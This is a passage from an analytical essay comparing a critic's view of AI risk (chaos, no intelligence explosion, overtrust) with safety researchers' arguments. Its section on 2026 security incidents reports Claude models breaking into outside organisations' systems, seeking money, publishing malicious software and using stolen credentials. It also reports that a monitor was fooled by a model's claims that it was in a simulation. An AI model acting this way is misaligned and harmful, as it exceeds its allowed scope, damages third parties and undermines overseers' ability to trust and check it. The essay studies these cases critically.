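Nielsen thinks the best reply is that societies usually fix problems as they arise, and could do so here by controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for genetic material. But he doubts that institutions would adapt quickly enough. He also admits that the case rests partly on simplified models. He uses "existential risk" loosely, to include disasters that kill billions but leave survivors.

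Dixon's argument about consciousness does not apply to this danger. He already thinks the serious risk comes from how people use AI, and Nielsen's scenario is an extreme version of that. Dixon can still answer that nobody will build a superintelligence, but then his case depends again on the forecast.

### The 2026 security incidents

Recent models offer some evidence about how AI systems pursue goals. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret piece of information on a target machine. It was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

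In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish malicious software in a public repository. This required an email address, which in turn required a phone number, so the model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. When that failed, it found a free email service. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

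Mythos 5 sought money without being told to, as a means to its task, much as the chess robot would. If goals require a self, as Dixon says, then the model had no goals, but it still found ways around obstacles and harmed real organisations, including the security company.

The case supports Yudkowsky and Soares less than they might hope. People had given the models the task of attacking something, and Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to evade oversight. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 case with unmistakable evidence that the internet was real, the model stopped, although weaker hints had made little difference. Another model stopped during the incident itself once it recognised that its target was real, though in most reruns it carried on. The models pursued somebody else's goal recklessly, but that does not show that they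 had alien desires.

The incidents also bear on whether developers can control how their models behave. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on additional exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries, including by giving up when a task is impossible. It then scored how much each version twisted the evidence to justify its actions, from 1 (best) to 10. The new version averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1, so training can help. But Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was, and the company could not find a single root cause.

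Anthropic also could not rely on the model's own account. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely took such statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, a judgement it withdrew in September. One automated monitor had the same weakness, flagging only about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning and about 50 percent when researchers removed it. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate independently.

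### Body, culture and the intelligence explosion

The 2026 models were still far from superintelligence. One way to get there would be an intelligence explosion, but François Chollet argued in 2017 that this is impossible because a mind depends too much on its body and culture to become ever more intelligent on its own. Dixon endorsed this reasoning in his 2018 Mind Matters article. Children who grow up in the wild never acquire language, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not even learn to move it. Since it takes a whole civilisation to build an advanced AI, Chollet expected no single AI to build a better one by itself.

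Yudkowsky answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepts that minds need experience, but asks why they should need much of it. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, played against itself for three days and surpassed the knowledge Go players had built up over many generations. Chollet had also pointed out that people with very high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains are nearly alike, so we can learn little from differences between people about what a very different mind could do. No chimpanzee, however clever, has built a rocket like those that took people to the Moon.

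Chollet's most mathematical point was the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world contains patterns, and illustrates this with an old rule for guessing how a possibly biased coin will land. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the chance of another head at

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

With four heads and no tails, that is 5/6. The rule learns the bias of any coin and loses very little if the coin is fair. It is more general than a rule that always guesses 73 percent, and a person, who can also spot repeating sequences, is more general still. A machine could be more general than a person without being good at every conceivable problem.

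The example of Go is less convincing. A program can play millions of games and score each one immediately, but a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow. Mathematics is more like Go, because software can check each step of a proof. Yudkowsky allows for such delays, guessing that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might be only fifty times faster. He also says his reply only rebuts Chollet's arguments against an intelligence explosion and is not a complete case for one.

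Dixon asks where the first culture came from, but this question hurts Chollet's argument more than it helps. Unless somebody gave people a ready-made culture, they must have built it from almost nothing, and a machine might do something similar. Yudkowsky makes this point when he writes that civilisation "taught itself". If Dixon's answer is that a designer provided the first culture, that would explain where human abilities came from but wouldn't limit what machines could do.

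Krakovna would expect general AI to pose an existential risk even if an intelligence explosion were impossible, because machines that reached or passed human level over months or years could still outpace governments.

### The argument from chaos

Dixon made a different case for limits on AI in *Does the Butterfly Effect Sharply Limit AI's Power?* (Mind Matters, 2019). In the early 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reran a computer model of the weather with slightly different starting values, and the results soon looked nothing like the first run. Dixon argues that AI also depends on imperfect measurements of a chaotic world, so even the most advanced system "will always miss" when it makes predictions.

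Dixon is right that chaos would limit a superintelligence. Suppose that the error in a forecast grows tenfold every day and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 1. If the error starts at 0.001, the forecast lasts three days. Making the initial measurements a thousand times more accurate adds only three more days. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use this kind of reasoning to show that no amount of intelligence could predict some things reliably. They think some human behaviour is probably among them, which would make people harder to manipulate.

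But they also write that intelligence is still useful in a chaotic world. A forecaster who cannot predict the weather on a given day next year can still predict the average for the season. People manage to build dams and win wars despite the chaos, partly by choosing plans that work in many circumstances and changing them when something goes wrong. A superintelligence would only need to do this better than its opponents.

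Chaos also makes a powerful machine harder for its makers to predict. Dixon recognized this in his 2019 article, which he ended by advising people to use AI only where they can verify its results or have enough safeguards in case the systems "go rogue".

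## The dangers Dixon considers real: misplaced trust in unreliable systems

Dixon thinks AI can do serious harm without having any goals, because people overtrust it, meaning they rely on it more than its reliability justifies. In Dixon's account, fluent output leads people to believe the system has a mind, and sellers encourage that belief. Institutions then let the system make decisions, and it fails in situations its training did not cover.

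### From ELIZA to Autopilot

In the third part of his Mind Matters review, Dixon goes back to ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum released at MIT in 1966. ELIZA looked for patterns in what someone typed and substituted words to make a reply. For example, it might find "I am" in a sentence and turn the rest into a question. Its most famous script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who draws answers out of clients without challenging them. Dixon calls this a clever choice because such a therapist can keep a conversation going while adding very little. Weizenbaum's secretary reportedly asked him to leave her alone with the program so that she could have "a real conversation". Weizenbaum later wrote that even short exposures to the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

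Dixon's explanation is that we meet minds only in living beings, and often infer a mind from words alone, as we do with text messages. A machine that imitates conversation well leads us to make the same inference.

Dixon's best example of sellers making things worse is Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs a driver who is ready to take over at any moment. In Mind Matters' *Autopilot Is NOT Just Another Word for "Asleep at the Wheel"*, he described how Jeremy Banner died in Florida in March 2019 when his Tesla drove under a truck crossing the road. Dixon thought Autopilot had probably misidentified the trailer as an overpass. A Tesla driver had died in a very similar crash in Florida in 2016. Dixon agreed with Tesla that Autopilot can improve safety if the driver pays attention, but objected that the company does not name or sell it as a system that needs attention, and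 that customers do not use it that way. Dutch police had recently needed a siren to wake a drunk driver asleep at the wheel of his Tesla.

People can also overtrust a system without thinking it has a mind. Autopilot does not hold conversations, yet a driver can stop watching the road simply because the car has coped so far. A system's good record may therefore be as dangerous as an ability to converse fluently.

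Dixon expects the same thing to happen in offices and public bodies. In a 2019 Mind Matters discussion, he wrote that people will "stupidly cede control" to machines for the sake of efficiency or out of philosophical blindness.

### How the systems fail

Dixon listed five problems with AI that learns from data in his 2018 Mind Matters article on AI winters:

- The training data leave out some of the cases a system will meet, so it may refuse loans unfairly or misread a medical condition.
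- The system makes ordinary mistakes, and because nobody can see why it chose an answer, wrong answers look just like right ones.
- It "fails off the edge", working well until conditions change and then failing completely.
- Other people trick it. Researchers once got Google's image recognition to label a turtle as a gun.
- People use it to make fake images and videos that viewers believe.

Dixon uses a hospital case as his example of an ordinary mistake. An AI system gave doctors a prediction that pneumonia patients with asthma would run a low risk of complications at home. These patients had done well in the past, but only because the hospital had always sent them to intensive care.

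Some made-up numbers show how the error arises. Suppose that 100 patients with asthma all go to intensive care and 5 develop complications, while 10 in every 100 other patients do. A system that looks only for correlations will rank the patients with asthma as safer. It has estimated

P(complications | asthma, intensive care)

but the doctors need to know

P(complications | asthma, sent home)

The records cannot supply this figure, because no patient with asthma went home. Dixon reports that, fortunately, nobody took the system's advice.

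He presents this as a mistake that can happen even with good data, but it is a better example of the problem of missing cases. It also shows how much his preferred safeguard, human judgement, depends on what people know. Doctors who knew how the hospital treated asthma could reject the advice, but someone who had only the records would have had no reason to object.

Dixon illustrates failing off the edge, or failing abruptly, with the death of Wei Huang, whose Tesla drove into a concrete highway barrier in 2018. He argues that machines fail this way because they use only zeros and ones. This is wrong, because computers routinely use zeros and ones to represent gradual quantities, and the same car can turn its wheels by a fraction of a degree. Dixon gives a better reason elsewhere when he says that a system that learns from examples may do badly on inputs unlike them, a weakness engineers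 call brittleness.

### Overtrust, bias and misuse

In the last part of his Mind Matters review, Dixon lists people whom AI has already harmed. He treats them all as victims of tools used inappropriately, but the cases differ in what went wrong and what would have prevented it.

Overtrust best explains the wrongful arrests. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, in front of his wife and young daughters, after facial recognition matched him to a man who had stolen watches. Dixon says it became clear that Williams was not the thief once officers looked at the footage, but he spent more than 30 hours in a cell. In April 2025, facial recognition identified Trevis Williams as a suspect in another case. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man police wanted, and had been 12 miles away. In both cases, police had evidence that could have shown them the match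 was wrong.

Lawyers made the same kind of error in a case before Judge Michael Wilner in California. In May 2025 he imposed $31,000 in sanctions on two law firms over AI-generated briefs that cited nonexistent cases. Wilner wrote that the brief had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, until he looked up the cases. He had almost included them in a judicial order.

The death of Adam Raine is harder to classify. Dixon writes that the teenager killed himself in April 2025 with encouragement from ChatGPT. As with ELIZA, a person confided in a machine, but calling this overtrust would imply that the mistake was the boy's. If Dixon's account is right, ChatGPT produced replies that nobody in distress should receive, regardless of how much they trust it.

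Bias is a separate problem. Dixon mentions banks that use AI to judge credit risk and a résumé-screening system that excluded graduates of two women's colleges. He also notes that both of the wrongly arrested men are black. An employer won't find bias by checking that a system works consistently, because a biased system can be consistent. The remedy is to compare the system's results for different groups and correct it or stop using it.

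Elijah Heacock, another teenager who killed himself, was the victim of a sextortion scam that used AI-generated nude images. This was deliberate misuse rather than misplaced trust, since the software did what the criminals wanted. More reliable image generators would make this crime easier, and telling users to be sceptical would do little to prevent it.

### The December 2025 examples

Dixon's more recent evidence that LLMs are unreliable comes from his December 2025 Mind Matters article and includes the puzzle about apples and oranges. ChatGPT did the sum correctly and ignored the irrelevant 122,291,744 apples belonging to a third character, Sally. Its fault was in how it read an ambiguous sentence, which it took to mean that Bobby has more apples than Eddy has oranges. A better answer would have pointed out the ambiguity, but many people would make the same assumption, and ChatGPT stated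 it in the first line of its reply, where a reader could see it.

The other item is a proper experiment by Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024). *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* examines what they call semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant word in a prompt influences the output. When they told the model GPT-4o that a man likes yellow and asked it to complete a sentence about his job, it wrote that he was a school bus driver. When they told it that a man likes koalas, it wrote that his favourite food was eucalyptus leaves.

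They wrote 109 prompts of this kind and paired each with a control that left out the extra word or concept. A program then measured whether the concept was closer in meaning to the test output or to the control output:

- score 1 if similarity(concept, test) > similarity(concept, control)
- score 0 if similarity(concept, test) < similarity(concept, control)
- score 0.5 if the two are equal

The leak rate is the average score, expressed as a percentage. A model that ignores the concept should score about 50 percent. Gonen and colleagues tested 13 models using three measures of similarity. Every model leaked on every measure, with rates from 61.2 to 85.5 percent. Two people who did not know the study's purpose also judged a sample of the outputs. For one Llama model, their judgments gave a rate of 66.7 percent, compared with 71.2 to 77.3 percent from the automatic measures. Models with extra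 training to follow instructions generally leaked more than the versions without it.

The effect is real, but it is weak evidence of how often chatbots mislead people. The researchers chose prompts that were likely to leak, and most of the prompts have no correct answer. The prompt about the man who likes yellow doesn't give his job, so "school bus driver" is an odd guess rather than a false statement. People show a related effect, called semantic priming, in which one word changes how they respond to the next. Dixon repeats Marcus's view that such associations underlie many hallucinations, the false statements LLMs make up. Gonen and colleagues suggest that leakage could produce wrong answers, but they did not measure how often it does.

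Dixon also relies on the safety researcher Owain Evans for evidence that people can push a model into harmful behaviour, so he uses some of the same evidence as the field he criticises.

### How brittle the newest models are

Better evidence on current systems comes from Google. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the results show whether a model that gets one variant right also gets the others right.

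The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. Yet each of the five got the answer at least once in four tries in every family, so they were capable of answering correctly but did not do so every time. Mistakes about what was in a picture made up 73 percent of wrong answers across all the models.

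These figures exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. But the figures still support Dixon's warning, and they show why trust is hard to get right, since someone who gets one good answer to a question will reasonably expect another next time. Small error rates also add up when an institution automates a long process. If each of ten steps independently succeeds 97 percent of the time, all ten succeed only about 74 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74).

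Dixon's explanation, that models do badly on prompts far from the patterns in their training, accounts for only part of this unreliability. It doesn't explain why a model can get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next, since the question is equally close to its training both times.

### Too much trust and too little

People do seem to trust LLMs more than they should when they cannot check the answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants 30 hard two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes per question. In the early conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group.

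Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed a helpful assistant 67 percent of the time and an unhelpful one 21 percent. Without that feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong still persuaded participants 48 percent of the time, and one that had always been right did no better. The questions were hard (students in a trial run got only 47 percent right), so participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness or law are often in the same position.

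Jones and colleagues found that conversations persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the assistant's answer, which fits Dixon's ELIZA story. But in another experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers only 65 percent. This doesn't fit his story, because people who trusted a chatbot simply because they mistook it for a person would have no reason to trust it more than a person.

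Expertise only partly protects people from trusting a faulty system. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of scans rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers.

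People can also make mistakes by trusting a system too little. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians dermatology questions, first alone and then with CORA, an assistant that cites medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where they started out right and CORA was wrong. When they started out wrong and CORA was right, they did not take its advice in 61 of 171 decisions. They therefore missed more correct answers through too little trust than through too much, although the balance would change with a less accurate assistant.

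Citations made overtrust worse. Physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. The numbers are small, but advice to check the sources is probably not enough. Judge Wilner could find out that a case did not exist by looking it up, but a real source that only seems to support a claim is much harder to catch.

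Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) makes distrust look even more harmful. Its system, MAI-DxO, has several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the results. It was right on 83 percent of 304 very difficult published cases, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. On emergency cases it scored 80 percent, compared with 47 percent. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports an objection that the physicians were generalists, while hospitals would normally give such cases to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the test was a simulation and did not establish outcomes for patients. Even so, a hospital that ignored such a system on principle might leave some patients with the wrong diagnosis.

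This does not contradict Dixon, who thinks AI can help doctors detect lung cancer. But he writes much more about people trusting machines too much than too little.

### Whether fear of extinction hides present harms

Dixon holds Yudkowsky and Soares partly responsible for the neglect of present harms. He made the same complaint in the 2019 Mind Matters discussion, when he wrote that worry about a science-fiction future "occludes our vision of the real problems". Many critics share this view. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and asks why people should not care about both present and future risks.

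Two political scientists in Zurich tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from its present harms (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, others read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do. In the later studies, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

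The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. The second study gave Dixon's view some support, since people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this drop was not quite statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests. The larger third study found no such drop.

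*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an article on the safety forum LessWrong, concludes from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion goes too far, because Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals thought after reading a few headlines. Governments and foundations have limited money and staff, and they might neglect present harms even if the public does not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the effect on individuals from the effect on institutions, and treats the latter as an open question.

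Evidence about institutions would also have to show that talk of extinction made them less careful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that such talk distracts people by feeding hype and investment. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried about extinction. Dixon gives no evidence for either explanation. He shows that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book about a different danger, but not that police, banks or courts would have been more careful without it.

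### Remedies

Dixon proposes modest remedies. In the 2018 Mind Matters article, he called for boundaries to protect against errors and for an end to "ridiculous hype". In 2025 he added that technology should make us better people, not replace us. He wants AI to remain a tool, and a person who knows its limits to make the decisions. He does not say who should set the boundaries or whether they should be legally binding.

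Safety researchers agree with much of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount contrary information. One remedy it suggests is helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs, which is close to Dixon's call to end the hype.

Krakovna and Dixon share a worry about human laziness. In a passage that Mind Matters quoted when it asked Dixon for comment, she argued that developers should keep a system near general intelligence off the internet, but feared that many would skip this precaution because it was inconvenient. Dixon thought her article was wrong about the danger, but he similarly fears that people will give up control for the sake of efficiency.

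Dixon and safety researchers disagree about how long human judgement can remain the safeguard. Dixon writes as though a careful person can always catch the machine's mistakes. But participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments became careful only when somebody told them the right answers, and people will get less of that help as they give AI harder work. Safety researchers add that a capable system might mislead the people checking it, or act before they can step in, as the Claude models did in the 2026 security incidents. They therefore want ways to test and control AI that do not depend on a person spotting each error. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect such methods to be ready in time, so they want developers to stop.
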